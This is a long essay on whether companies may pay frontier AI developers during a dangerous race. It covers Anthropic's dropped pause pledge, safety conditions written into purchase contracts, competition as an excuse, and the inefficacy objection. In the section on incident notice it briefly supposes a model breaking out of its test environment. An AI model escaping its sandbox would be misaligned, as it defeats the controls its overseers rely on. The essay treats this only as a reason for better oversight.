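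Anthropic gives three reasons for the change. Tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company might be unable to put the strictest safeguards in place alone. These reasons are plausible, and a promise that a company can't keep is of little use. But they also suit a company that wants to keep selling. Buyers who had chosen Anthropic for its pause pledge lost that pledge and had no say in the decision.

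The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause, and that some companies had made their pledges depend on what competitors do. So far, competition has spread exceptions to safety commitments as well as safeguards. A developer may copy a measure that takes little time, such as admitting evaluators, and still refuse to stop while its rivals continue.

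### The safest developer is also racing

Anthropic comes first in both ratings, but it is also one of the companies that set the pace, as its prospectus makes clear. Zvi infers from the prospectus that Anthropic will slow down only if its rivals do. The one exception he finds is that Anthropic will admit embedded evaluators whatever its rivals do. He also thinks automated AI research is the core of the business plan.

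Passages that journalists quote from the filing fit this reading. Anthropic told investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, it also acknowledged that new models could develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them. Amodei's promise to take as long as necessary counts against this reading, but he doesn't say what would make a delay necessary, so a buyer can't yet check whether he is keeping it.

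Anthropic told the same investors that the market will reward safe AI, Dagens PS reports, but also that safety work takes a lot of resources and may not pay off. These admissions are more credible than the prediction about the market, because a company has no commercial reason to exaggerate the cost of its safety work. The sales figures don't show whether safety work is profitable. Yeni Şafak reports that more than 80% of revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, so a buyer who picks Anthropic for its caution is funding a business that depends on frequent releases.

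Anthropic explained releasing Opus 5.5 so soon after Amodei's call by saying that the call concerned only future models that could fully automate AI research. That is consistent, but it means that buyers who reward Anthropic's caution today are relying on what it will do later, when slowing down would mean giving up much more. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who joined Anthropic for its reputation on safety and left in September, believes its safety work is sincere but hard to protect while competitors are advancing, according to The State of AI, a little-known news site.

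Anthropic's defenders reply that someone will lead the race anyway. They argue that if Anthropic stopped, its customers would move to OpenAI, Google or xAI, and a less careful company would build the most dangerous systems first. The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?* reports that Anthropic goes further and holds that it must build more powerful AI to make AI safer. Any developer can claim that its rivals are less careful, so the defenders' argument is only as strong as the outside evidence that one company is more careful.

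The case also depends on how much the careful developer's participation speeds up the race. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10% if the careful developer leads and 12% if a rival does. If a group of buyers switches to the careful developer and raises its chance of leading by one percentage point, the overall risk falls by one hundredth of the difference, or 0.02 percentage points. But if the extra competition leaves everyone less time for safety and raises the risk by more than 0.02 points whoever leads, the switch does net harm.

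These numbers are invented, but they show why the size of the safety gap matters. If the chance of catastrophe were 30% under the rival, the same switch would reduce the risk by 0.2 points and could outweigh ten times as much added haste. The ratings suggest a large gap between Anthropic and xAI and a small one between Anthropic and OpenAI. The case for switching to Claude is therefore fairly good for a bank that uses Grok and weaker for one that uses ChatGPT.

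Developers that lose customers are also likely to rush. Dagens PS, relaying Reuters, describes Opus 5.5 as Anthropic's answer to the success of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A developer that loses an account without being told why will probably assume that its model wasn't good enough and hurry to build a better one. A buyer who switches for safety reasons should at least tell its old supplier which practice would bring the buyer back.

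## The case for buying on safety conditions written into the contract

Customers couldn't hold Anthropic to its pledge to pause, because the pledge was in a policy Anthropic was free to rewrite, not in their contracts. A buyer can avoid this problem by paying only if the developer accepts safety conditions in the contract. Supporters argue that a paying customer can ask for things an outsider can't, such as a confidential audit report or early warning of an accident.

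Asking for these conditions can also help a buyer judge whether a developer intends to keep its safety promises. A developer has little to lose by letting customers leave if it breaks those promises, unless it expects to break them. Company lawyers resist most new obligations, so a refusal doesn't prove bad intentions. But if one developer agrees to a condition and its rival refuses, the buyer has learned something about them that published safety grades don't cover.

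This approach suits a company that will buy a model anyway and wants something for the public in return. It won't satisfy people who think it is wrong to pay any frontier developer.

### What the standard contracts cover

Most enterprise buyers start from a contract the developer wrote. The table compares Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* with the May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement for businesses.

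| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the customer's data | No | No, unless the customer agrees |
| Deleting the data | On request, with exceptions for legal duties and backups | Within 30 days of the contract's end, with similar exceptions |
| Lawsuits the developer covers | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims |
| Notice of model changes | None in the main terms | If an update materially reduces what the service can do |
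| Limit on damages | Fees for the previous 12 months, with exceptions | Fees for the previous 12 months, with exceptions |
| Customer's right to leave early | At any time, on notice | Only for certain causes, such as a breach that OpenAI fails to correct |

OpenAI has since updated its agreement. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' terms, quotes a version dated 1 January 2026 that still lets customers leave after a loss of functionality and still excludes indirect losses.

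Both companies' terms protect outsiders from the customer but do little to protect them from the developer. Anthropic's customers must follow its usage policy, and Anthropic can suspend those who don't. OpenAI can suspend a customer whose use of the service could harm other people. But neither company promises in its main terms to follow its own safety framework, report an accident in training or hold back a dangerous model. OpenAI's duty to give notice of changes doesn't cover a new model that is far more capable, and so perhaps more dangerous.

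Developers have recently added to customers' duties. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, make customers responsible for supervising AI agents and for whatever the agents do on their behalf. ConductAtlas reports that Google Cloud has also extended its restrictions on customers to cover agents. It's reasonable to hold a customer responsible for the access it gives an agent, but the customer can't inspect how the developer trained the agent.

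### Terms a buyer could add

A buyer has to put its conditions in the right document. OpenAI treats any terms in a customer's purchase order as void, but the order form that both sides sign overrides the standard agreement. Anthropic accepts a customer's changes only in a written amendment signed by both parties.

The easiest condition to check is that the developer won't weaken its published safety framework. Anyone can compare two versions of a public document, and research groups such as GovAI already do. It is much harder to tell whether the developer follows the framework internally, and a buyer would have to rely on auditors or staff for that. If the developer weakens the framework, the realistic remedy is to let the buyer leave without paying the rest of its minimum spending commitment. A drawback is that developers may make vaguer promises in future if customers can punish them for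 weakening one.

Buyers could also require notice of serious incidents, including those in internal testing. JPMorgan Chase's *Supplier Minimum Control Requirements* (2025) requires suppliers to notify the bank when an incident affects its data or the services it receives. That rule would not cover a model that broke out of its test environment without touching any customer's files, although such an incident might reveal more about the risk of catastrophe. Buyers would struggle to detect a breach of the wider duty, because the developer might be the only one who knew of the incident until an employee or a victim spoke up. The buyer could then end the contract, but it would have little loss to sue for. Buyers should also ask for permission to pass the notice to a regulator, since confidentiality rules might otherwise stop them from warning anyone.

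OpenAI already gives customers a copy of its latest outside security audit once a year if they ask. A buyer could ask for a similar report on whether the developer followed its safety framework. If the report doesn't arrive by the agreed date, the breach is obvious, and the contract could let the buyer hold back new spending until it does. A weak report is a harder problem because the developer normally chooses and pays the auditor. The two sides could agree on a list of acceptable auditors, and the buyer could ask which teams and records the auditor was given access to.

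A condition on test results would let the buyer see how a new model did on tests for dangerous capabilities before using it. JPMorgan Chase already expects suppliers to tell it in advance about changes that materially affect its services. If the buyer's engineers choose which model their software calls, they can enforce the condition on test results themselves by staying with the old model. That works only while the developer keeps the old model available, and it doesn't delay the new model's release to everyone else.

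Protection for staff who report dangers would make the other conditions easier to enforce, since employees may be the only people who know about a breach. But an employee fired for speaking up probably couldn't enforce the customer's contract. OpenAI's agreement, for example, gives rights only to OpenAI and the customer. A buyer could instead require the developer to promise in its employment contracts not to retaliate, so that staff could enforce the promise themselves. The buyer could check the standard wording of those contracts and end its own contract with the developer if a court found that the developer had broken the promise.

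### A sample clause and a breach of it

OpenAI already accepts a version of this idea for data security. If it changes its security measures in a way that materially weakens them as a whole, the customer has five business days to end the agreement. A similar clause for catastrophic risk might read:

> If the Developer removes or weakens any commitment in the safety framework attached to this order, it must tell the Customer within five business days. From the date of the change until 60 days after that notice, the Customer may end this order or continue it without a minimum spend. Either way, the Customer pays only for what it uses, and the Developer refunds unused credit if the Customer leaves. The Customer may publicly explain its decision. If the parties disagree about whether the Developer has weakened a commitment, the reviewer named in this order will decide within 30 days.

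Suppose an insurer commits to spend at least $2.4 million in a year with a developer that uses this clause. Five months later, after the insurer has spent $1 million, the developer changes its framework. It had promised not to train a more capable model until certain safeguards were in place, and now it only recommends that the whole industry wait for them. The insurer gives notice that it is leaving.

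The developer replies that it has also begun publishing regular risk reports, so the framework is no weaker overall. GovAI described a similar mixture of changes at Anthropic in February. The developer might win under a clause that covered only an overall weakening, as OpenAI's security clause does. But the sample clause covers any weakened commitment, so the reviewer only has to compare the old promise with the new one. The reviewer sides with the insurer, which leaves the contract without paying the remaining $1.4 million.

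Under OpenAI's standard agreement, a customer that ended its contract without cause would owe that $1.4 million immediately. Suing for damages wouldn't help much either, because the model works as well as before and the insurer would struggle to show that the weaker promise had cost it anything. If it did prove $300,000 in switching costs, the money would compensate the insurer but wouldn't benefit the public. Anthropic's pay-as-you-go customers can already leave at any time, so the clause would mainly give them prompt notice and a refund of unused credit.

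The insurer's right to explain its decision matters because OpenAI's agreement bars both sides from making public statements about their relationship without permission. Without that right, a customer that left over safety could be unable to say publicly why it left.

The insurer may also find that no rival makes a better promise, since several leading developers have weakened their pledges to pause, so the clause allows it to remain a customer without a minimum commitment. The insurer keeps a tool it needs, and the developer loses guaranteed income that it could have shown to investors. But $1.4 million is about 0.004% of OpenAI's expected revenue for 2026, so the clause would put real pressure on a developer of that size only if many customers had it in their contracts.

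The clause is much weaker against a secret breach. If the developer left the framework unchanged but skipped a required test, the insurer would probably never find out without the audit condition. Even with it, the insurer might not learn of the missing test until months after the model's release.

### What customers have won before

Customers have changed software suppliers' practices before, most clearly over data security. In a SOC 2 report, an independent accountant examines how a service company protects the data it handles. The American accountants' professional body introduced these reports around 2010. No general law requires software firms to buy one, but many large customers began to demand them, and suppliers found it easier to show everyone the same report than to answer each customer's questions. Reports of this kind are now so routine that OpenAI offers its security audit in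 its standard agreement.

An equivalent of the SOC 2 report for catastrophic risk could spread the same way, but it would be harder to write. Accountants can check whether a company removes former employees' passwords, whereas experts still disagree about how to test whether a model is safe. Customers also wanted SOC 2 reports mainly to protect their own data.

In April 2025, JPMorgan Chase's chief information security officer told suppliers that such reports weren't enough. His *An open letter to third-party suppliers* (Opet, 2025) urged software companies to put security ahead of rushing out new features. It also called for "continuous, demonstrable evidence" that their protections worked, instead of reliance on yearly compliance checks (Energy Central, *An Open Letter to Third-Party Suppliers*). He blamed fierce competition for many suppliers favouring new features over security (Infosecurity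 Magazine, *JPMorgan CISO Urges SaaS Security Reset*). His diagnosis resembles the argument about the AI race.

Shashoua (2025) reported in *Third-Party Risk Alarm* that the letter drew a lot of attention at a major security conference and well beyond it. In IBM's *The software supply chain was always vulnerable*, one supplier responded that companies need to settle who is accountable for securing the generative AI they buy from others.

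It's less clear whether the letter changed what suppliers did. In December 2025, JPMorgan Chase began requiring a list of the components in each supplier's software and made simulated attacks mandatory. But the bank had also updated its requirements in March, before the letter, so the December changes may have been routine. It also dropped some requirements, including an explicit one to tell it about fraud and security threats, and added none specific to AI. If one of the world's largest banks can't easily show that its public demand slowed a software company's releases, a smaller customer shouldn't expect a letter to slow the AI race.

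Copyright offers a closer precedent, because customers' requests changed AI companies' own contracts. According to Synthedia's *Google Adds Broad Generative AI Indemnity*, Google told customers that many of them had asked for explicit protection against lawsuits over its training data, and it agreed to cover such claims. Google Cloud put the promise in its public terms, so existing customers got it without renegotiating. Anthropic later offered similar protection with some exceptions, according to the legal news site Mondaq. Both companies took on a new and possibly expensive duty to reassure buyers. But those buyers were worried about being sued themselves, and few have an equally direct reason to demand protection for strangers.

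The European Union's model clauses for buying AI aim to protect people outside the contract. Experts working with the European Commission wrote them for public bodies and updated them in 2025 to reflect the EU's AI Act. The fuller version, for uses the Act treats as high-risk, covers risk management, documentation, human oversight and audits. A private hospital or bank could copy much of it. The US General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, has drafted its own AI clause.

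The EU clauses make it cheaper for a buyer to ask for safety terms, because its lawyers don't have to draft them from scratch. But the clauses are voluntary, and it's unclear whether any frontier developer has changed its practices because of them. The clauses also focus on how an AI system works in a particular use, such as deciding who receives a benefit. A buyer worried about the race would have to add terms on how the developer trains and tests its next general-purpose model.

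### Where a contract stops working

Some customers have much more bargaining power than others. JPMorgan Chase can impose its own rules on many suppliers, and changes to its *Supplier Code of Conduct* take effect as soon as the bank posts them. Anthropic has altered its standard terms for American government agencies that buy through a reseller. A dentist's office that signs up online has to accept the terms on the screen. Small customers will mostly get safety conditions only if larger ones persuade a developer to change its standard contract, as happened with copyright.

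Resellers can separate even a large buyer from the developer. Under Google Cloud's *Termini di Servizio Specifici*, the Italian version of its service terms, the "customer" in a resale is generally the reseller, so a company that buys from one can't assume Google's promises cover it. Software firms create a similar gap when they build a developer's models into their products. ServiceNow, for example, signed a three-year deal in January to use OpenAI's models and reportedly promised OpenAI a certain amount of revenue, according to SiliconANGLE's *ServiceNow partners with OpenAI to develop and deploy enterprise-grade AI agents* (2026). A ServiceNow client probably can't set conditions for OpenAI, but it could ask ServiceNow for the option of using another developer's model.

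A buyer who uses a cloud marketplace sometimes still has a contract with the developer. Anthropic's separate terms for customers who used Claude through Google's cloud gave them a direct agreement with Anthropic (Anthropic, 2024). Before negotiating, a buyer should find out what each company has promised it.

Even a direct contract offers the public little compensation. If a model helped someone start an epidemic, Anthropic's average large customer could usually recover no more than its last year's fees, about $2.2 million. The people who fell ill would have to rely on other law. A buyer could ask for a large fixed payment to the victims or to a safety charity, but courts in many countries won't enforce a sum they regard as a penalty. Anthropic and OpenAI also send most disputes to private arbitration, so other customers might never learn that a developer had broken a contract.

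Conditions also reach products more easily than training. A bank can refuse to switch on a new model, but the developer's own staff may already have used it for months to build the next one. If the greatest danger comes from such internal use, a buyer that checks only finished products will act too late. Conditions on audits and incidents can cover that earlier period if they explicitly include unreleased models. A buyer that cares most about preventing catastrophe and can get only one of these terms should therefore ask for an audit that covers unreleased models rather than test results on the model it is about to use.

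## The case that competition excuses the buyer

Some buyers accept that the race is dangerous and still think they may pay for it without asking anything in return. Suppose a software company with 50 programmers has rivals that all use AI agents to write code. If it refuses to use them, its rivals release features sooner and charge less. It loses clients and lays off staff, and its owners lose what they invested. The AI developers lose little revenue, because the clients move to rivals that buy their agents. The refusal has hurt people the company is responsible for without making anyone else safer.

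Those who argue this way add that controlling dangerous production should be left to the law, since only a government can stop every company at once. Some also hold that managers have a duty to the company's owners to make the purchase, because the money isn't the managers' to spend on a cause.

### Justification and excuse

A person has a justification for an act if it was right, all things considered, and an excuse if it was wrong but they don't deserve blame for it. A hiker who breaks into an empty cabin to survive a blizzard has a justification. A clerk who helps robbers empty customers' safe-deposit boxes because they threaten to beat him may have done wrong, but few people would blame him.

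A buyer whose purchase is justified can keep buying and recommend the same to others. If competition only excuses the purchase, the buyer is still taking part in a wrong, so it should buy no more than it has to, look for a way out and stop when the competitive pressure ends.

Competition can support either claim if it creates a necessity. A plea of necessity requires that the threat be serious, that the company have no less harmful way to meet it, and that the harm it causes not be out of proportion to the harm it avoids. Losing the company is a serious threat, but a slightly thinner profit margin isn't. The plea also fails if the company could manage with an older model, buy a frontier model only for the work that needs it, or ask for safety terms. Proportion is the hardest condition to judge, because one small firm's purchases may add almost nothing to the risk of catastrophe while all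 purchases together add a great deal.

Companies also have more time than the clerk. A board that sees the pressure coming years ahead can prepare for it, and a board that builds its company's whole product around a single frontier model has created part of the necessity itself.

### What managers owe their owners

*A Friedman doctrine*, by the economist Milton Friedman (1970), is the best-known defence of the claim about managers. He thought they should use a company's money only to seek profit for its shareholders. According to the business site Trellis, he also argued that companies which take on social responsibilities become less competitive because they accept limits their rivals don't. On this view, a manager who fears an AI catastrophe can donate her own salary to safety research but shouldn't cancel a profitable contract.

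Friedman did say that managers serving their owners must follow society's basic rules, including those "embodied in ethical custom" (quoted in DBx, 2019, *Quotation of the Day*). No such custom currently forbids paying a frontier developer, so his view favours buying. Oddly, it also implies that the first managers to refuse would be failing their owners until enough others joined them to make refusal a custom. A sole owner who refuses avoids this problem because she is spending her own money.

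The philosopher Jason Brennan thinks the theory that managers should serve shareholders is either false or empty. His objection applies to companies that buy frontier AI. If managers must do anything legal that is profitable, they must do grave harm when it is profitable and lawmakers have overlooked it. If they need only seek profit by ethical means, the theory doesn't settle whether buying frontier AI is ethical.

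If it would be wrong for owners to make a purchase themselves, it is also wrong for a manager to make it for them. A manager's duty to owners is still a good reason not to give up a valuable tool on a whim.

### What competition permits

The philosopher Joseph Heath, in *An Adversarial Ethic for Business*, agrees that competition allows some hard conduct. He distinguishes dealings between firms in a market from dealings within a firm, where people are supposed to cooperate. A shop may undercut its neighbour to win customers, but a manager would be wrong to treat a colleague that way.

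Heath allows this because competition tends to make good use of resources, but it does so only when prices include the costs a product imposes on other people. If a factory's smoke makes its neighbours ill and the factory pays them nothing, its profit no longer shows that it does more good than harm. Economists call such an unpaid cost a negative externality, a kind of market failure. Endörfer and Larue, in *What’s the Point of Efficiency?*, sum up Heath's rule for business as "Do not exploit market failures".

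The danger to strangers from the AI race is an externality too. Suppose a task costs $100 when staff do it and $60 with a frontier model. If buying the model adds $10 of expected harm to strangers, the full cost is $70 and the purchase still makes sense. If it adds $50, the full cost is $110, and the buyer saves money only because strangers bear the risk. Nobody knows the true figure. But a rival making the same saving doesn't reduce the harm from the buyer's own purchase, so competition alone can't justify that purchase.

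A buyer might reply that the developer creates the risk and should be the one to reduce it. The developer does have the larger duty, but both the buyer and the developer gain when the price excludes the cost of the risk.

Heath's critics doubt that his approach works in real markets, and Steinberg (2017) rejects it for that reason in *The Inapplicability of the Market-Failures Approach in a Non-Ideal World*. Endörfer and Larue argue that it is too demanding if firms must act as an efficient market would require, and not demanding enough if they may do less. AI buyers face the first problem because almost any purchase causes some unpriced harm, as with Budolfson's breakfast cereal. But if market failures are that common, profit is even weaker evidence that a purchase is right.

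### Leaving the danger to the law

A rule that binds every company removes the disadvantage of being careful, which no single buyer can do alone. A buyer that pays for frontier AI only because its rivals do should therefore welcome such a rule. If it says that governments should handle the danger and then pays lobbyists to fight their attempts, competition no longer excuses it.

Friedman's limits don't clearly forbid that lobbying, since a manager could defend it as a way to protect profits. Heath does forbid it, because his rules for firms, as listed in a review of his book *Morality, Competition, and the Firm*, include minimising negative externalities and not opposing regulation meant to correct market imperfections. A buyer that cites competitive pressure as an excuse should go further and publicly support a binding rule, because that is the most direct way to end the pressure.

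A buyer may still object to a badly written rule. *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* (Texas Border Business, 2026) reports a US Chamber of Commerce survey in which six in ten small businesses worried about the legal costs of differing state laws on privacy and AI. This worry is a reason to want one national law, and a firm that shares it should check whether its trade association is instead asking for no law at all.

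The appeal to law is weakest while the law is inadequate. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that cover frontier developers, but the race continues. Heath expects firms to follow his rules in addition to the law, partly because regulation leaves gaps. A buyer that waits for legislators leaves strangers to bear the risk in the meantime.

### What firms gain from adopting AI

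Most American firms do not use AI, which suggests that going without it does not usually put a firm out of business. The Minneapolis Fed's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* put the share that use AI at 22% in August 2026. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which draws on the same Census Bureau survey, gives 24.6% for the two weeks to 4 October. Willison (2026) calculated in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that the figure was 40.7% among firms with at least 250 employees. The Census question covers AI of every kind, so some of these firms pay no frontier developer.

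Other surveys find much wider use. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of the firms used AI. The share was 86% among small businesses that had been through a Goldman Sachs training programme, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). The samples and questions differ too much to say which figure is right, but a board shouldn't assume that all its rivals have adopted AI.

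Most adopters can't point to a gain in profit. In *The state of AI in 2026*, a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people from May and June, 37% credited AI with any improvement in their organisation's earnings (Tinkoff, Van der Veken et al., 2026). That share hadn't changed in a year, although more organisations were using AI at scale. About 6% credited AI with at least 5% of earnings and called its value significant. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, 89% of executives saw no effect on sales per employee over the previous three years. On average they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, but they answered before February 2026, and AI agents have improved a lot since then.

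This evidence weakens the excuse less than it first seems. If every firm in a trade adopts a tool and passes the savings on to customers, none earns more, but a firm that refused would still lose business. Michael Chui, who co-wrote the McKinsey survey, observes that companies increasingly treat chatbots as a necessary cost of doing business, like office software. The best test would compare firms that refuse AI with similar firms that adopt it, and average gains among adopters are no substitute. The figures do more to weaken the claim that managers have a duty to their firms' owners to buy AI, since most respondents couldn't identify any extra earnings.

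The evidence of a competitive advantage is strongest in programming. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose technology chief set a target in June 2025 of doubling the number of pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for approval) per engineer within a year. By April 2026 the average engineer was submitting 2.09 times as many as before the target. Part of that rise might have happened anyway, and the researchers' main estimate of the gain from AI is 1.46 times. They treat the company's results as an upper bound because it put no limit on spending on AI tools.

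They couldn't measure what the extra code was worth. Reviewers also fell behind, and the share of pull requests reviewed by a human dropped from 89% to 68%. A competitor without AI would face a company that writes far more code but doesn't necessarily have a better product.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. AI tools raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan. The researchers attribute the gap to the stages that still depend on people, which hold back the rest. They also found more new apps in the main app stores but no rise in total use. If more apps compete for the same amount of use, a firm that refuses AI could lose customers to rivals even though AI has created no new demand.

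### Where refusal could sink a firm

Software companies have the strongest case that they need to buy frontier AI. They now compete with their own customers as well as their rivals. In the McKinsey survey, 32% of respondents said their organisations had decided against buying a software product because they could build it with coding agents. But the pressure varies among software companies. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI adoption raised output by 44% in code collections started since 2022. The rise in older ones was 12%, which could be due to chance. A firm that maintains an old system would probably lose less by refusing to buy than a start-up would.

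Most trades are under less pressure. Garcia Luna (2026), in *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly*, reports that nearly four in ten American firms in information and professional services use AI, compared with fewer than one in ten in farming, transport, construction, and hotels and restaurants. The most common reason firms gave for not planning to use AI was that it didn't apply to their work. A builder who refuses to use a chatbot may spend longer on quotes and adverts but is unlikely to go bankrupt over it, whereas refusing could endanger a marketing agency that sells writing and images.

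Many small businesses feel they depend on AI. In the Chamber of Commerce survey, 75% of those using it said that limited access would hurt their profits, though the Chamber lobbies for business, and a firm can lose some profit without closing. PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring* reports that 57% of small firms with growing revenue used AI often, against 29% of those with flat revenue, but growing firms may have more work to give it. In the same survey, 23% of small firms had gained customers who specifically wanted a person to do the work, so refusing to use AI can attract business.

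A buyer who claims necessity also has to show it for each use. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) found in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* that 57% of American firms with AI used it in only one to three business functions, most often sales and marketing. A software company may need agents only for writing code, just as the bank needs a model for its security team but not for marketing. Most public bodies, such as tax offices, can't use the excuse because they have no competitors.

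### Developers give the same excuse

Anthropic's defenders argue that if it stopped developing frontier AI, its rivals would take its customers and the race would go on. A company that buys from Anthropic can make the same argument about its own rivals. If competition excuses the buyer, it is fair to ask why it doesn't also excuse the developer.

Anthropic's defenders offer a justification when they claim that its work makes the world safer than it would otherwise be, whereas a buyer that merely wants to stay in business is offering an excuse. A developer that says it can't slow down because it would lose customers is offering the same excuse, and the same conditions should apply.

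Competition excuses developers much less than buyers when the harm each contributes to is weighed against what each would lose. At the company He and colleagues studied, spending on Anthropic's coding tool reached $856 per programmer in April 2026. At that rate, the software company with 50 programmers would pay about $514,000 a year, roughly one part in 80,000 of the $40 billion or more that organisations pay Anthropic and OpenAI. The company's survival may depend on that spending. A frontier developer's investors and staff would also suffer if it failed, but it builds the systems that could cause the catastrophe, and no company's survival justifies a serious risk of that.

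Developers could also agree to slow down together, a less harmful option that a small buyer lacks. Agreement is easier for them because there are only a handful, and OpenAI has already matched Anthropic's promise to admit outside evaluators. It is therefore consistent to accept the excuse of competition from a small software company and reject it from a developer.

The same reasoning counts against the largest buyers. Anthropic's top five customers paid it an average of more than $1.6 billion each in the first nine months of 2026. A customer of that size can't call its contribution trivial, and it could demand safety terms that a company with 50 programmers would never get.

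## Whether one buyer's choice makes a difference

The software company with 50 programmers would pay about $514,000 a year for AI. Its owner might accept everything critics say about the race and still point out that, without her money, developers would build the same models just as fast. Philosophers call this the inefficacy objection. For frontier AI it has four steps:

1. The danger of the race gives a buyer a reason to stop paying only if stopping has a real chance of reducing the danger.
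2. One buyer's decision to stop has no such chance, because no developer changes its plans over a single customer.
3. Buying benefits the buyer.
4. The danger therefore gives a single buyer no reason to stop, and the benefit gives it a reason to buy.

Almost every buyer can argue that its own choice makes no difference. Thousands of companies could each be right about this and still together pay for a race that all of them would prefer to end.

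### The expected-value reply

The philosophers Peter Singer, Alastair Norcross and Shelly Kagan reject the second step because a small chance of a large effect is worth as much, on average, as a certain small effect. Their example is factory-farmed chicken. In *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), Kagan imagines a butcher who orders chickens in crates of 25 and reorders each time he has sold another 25. Most purchases change nothing. But a customer who doesn't know how many the butcher has sold has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 more, so on average, buying a chicken makes the farm raise one more (1/25 × 25 = 1).

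If a butcher orders a crate of T chickens after every T sales, each customer has a 1 in T chance of triggering an order. Each purchase therefore adds an average of one chicken to the butcher's orders, whatever the size of the crate.

Kagan then corrects a detail by noting that the day's total matters and a customer's place in the queue does not. If the butcher sells 67 chickens, he orders two crates, as he would have if he had sold 66, so none of the 67 customers made a difference, including the one who bought the fiftieth chicken. If he sells exactly 50, all 50 customers made a difference, because if any one of them had not bought a chicken, he would have sold 49 and ordered one fewer crate. A customer who can't predict the total still has a 1 in 25 chance that it will be a multiple of 25, so the average effect of a purchase is unchanged.

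He allows an exception for people with special information. Someone who knew for certain that 66 others would buy a chicken that day could buy one without affecting any order. Much of the later debate is about how common such knowledge is.

### Buffers and waste

Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, thinks slack in supply is common enough to defeat the reply that one purchase makes an average difference in expectation. He imagines a man called Richard who prints 20,000 cheap paper T-shirts a month, sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and gets rid of the rest. If he ever sold more than 18,000 in a month, he would print 25,000 the next month, so one more sale could trigger 5,000 extra shirts. For each sale to add one shirt on average, the chance of that would have to be about 1 in 5,000. But anyone who knows Richard's sales record knows the chance is far smaller,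 because he never gets near 18,000.

The unsold shirts are a buffer, meaning slack that absorbs small changes in demand before they affect how much the producer makes. Budolfson finds buffers throughout the meat trade. Supermarkets sell out-of-date meat to dog food plants. Ranchers base the number of cattle they raise mostly on their land, their budget and the cost of feed, and those who lease grazing land from the government tend to fill every permit they can get, regardless of the current price of beef. He concludes that the expected effect of buying one portion of meat is much closer to zero than to the average effect of everyone's purchases.

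Producers can be insensitive to sales for other reasons. Michaelson's *Act Consequentialism and Inefficacy* describes a billionaire who raises as many chickens as the world's resources allow because he enjoys killing them, and sells the carcasses as a sideline. A boycott would not save any of the chickens. At the other extreme, Michaelson imagines a company that raises a chicken only after a customer orders one. He thinks real meat producers are closer to the billionaire than they first appear, because land and water limit production more than demand does.

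Michaelson also shows that knowing the usual level of demand can lower a customer's chance of making a difference, though by less than he suggests. In his example, a butcher reorders 25 chickens once he has sold 23, and other customers' daily purchases follow the total of two twelve-sided dice. One more sale triggers the order only if the others buy exactly 22 chickens, a total that comes up in three throws out of 144. Michaelson calls such days exceedingly rare, but the expected effect of buying a chicken is still 25 × 3/144, or about half a chicken.

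### What buffers can't absorb

In *Counting Your Chickens*, Isaacs, Lerner and Russell (2022) concede Budolfson's point about T-shirts, that a purchase is not guaranteed to have a 1 in T chance of triggering an order of T units. They defend the weaker claim that the expected effect of one purchase is usually not far below the average effect of many purchases.

They begin with evidence that large changes in demand do change production. An economic estimate implies that if Americans bought a million more chickens, farms would raise about 760,000 more, rather than a million, because higher prices would put off some other customers. The average effect is therefore 0.76 chickens per purchase, so at least one of the million purchases must have an effect that large or larger. A million extra purchases in a week, scattered across the country, come to fewer than three per supermarket. It would be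 strange if the first had almost no chance of affecting production and a later one had a large chance.

Another argument from Isaacs and colleagues allows for buffers of any size. Production may stay flat over a wide range of sales and then jump, but customers don't know where in that range total sales will fall. Averaging over the possible totals smooths out the jumps. If a customer expects Americans to eat 9.6 billion chickens in a year, give or take 10 million, Isaacs and colleagues calculate that buying one more chicken leads farms to raise at least 0.68 more on average. This conclusion doesn't apply to Richard's customers, but only because they know his sales so precisely.

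Waste by itself doesn't stop a buyer's choice from affecting production. Suppose one shop orders exactly the number of chickens it expects to sell, while another always orders a thousand more and throws away the leftovers. The second shop's order still rises and falls with sales in the same way. Steven McMullen and Matthew Halteman, who study the economics and ethics of food, similarly note that some waste stays the same whatever customers do, and that a warehouse which restocks only when nearly empty works like a very large crate. Firms that base their reserves on past sales also pass on changes in demand when they next adjust those reserves.

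A long supply chain doesn't strengthen the objection much either. If each of two links lost nine signals out of ten, only one in a hundred would reach the farm. But that would cut the effect of a million purchases to a hundredth as well as the effect of one, and the evidence shows that a million purchases have a large effect.

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell compares the buffer with the number of people willing to abstain. Suppose the buffer is $5 billion, meaning that a developer would change its plans only if it lost that much yearly revenue. If all the buyers who would refuse on moral grounds spend $500 million together, they can't change the developer's plans even as a group, so it is no paradox that each of them alone has no effect. If they spend $8 billion, none of them can be confident that the developer's losses will stay within the buffer. This is a good answer to the charge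 that a morality based on consequences defeats itself. But it doesn't show which case a buyer is in, and a buyer who knows that the others won't act still has little chance of making a difference.

Budolfson is therefore right that arithmetic alone can't settle the question. He also infers from the existence of buffers that a buyer's effect is close to zero, but that follows only for buyers who know that demand is far from any trigger. Whether a frontier AI customer makes a difference depends on how precisely outsiders can predict a developer's revenue and on whether a large loss of revenue would change what the developer builds.

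### A $10 million customer and a $1 billion block

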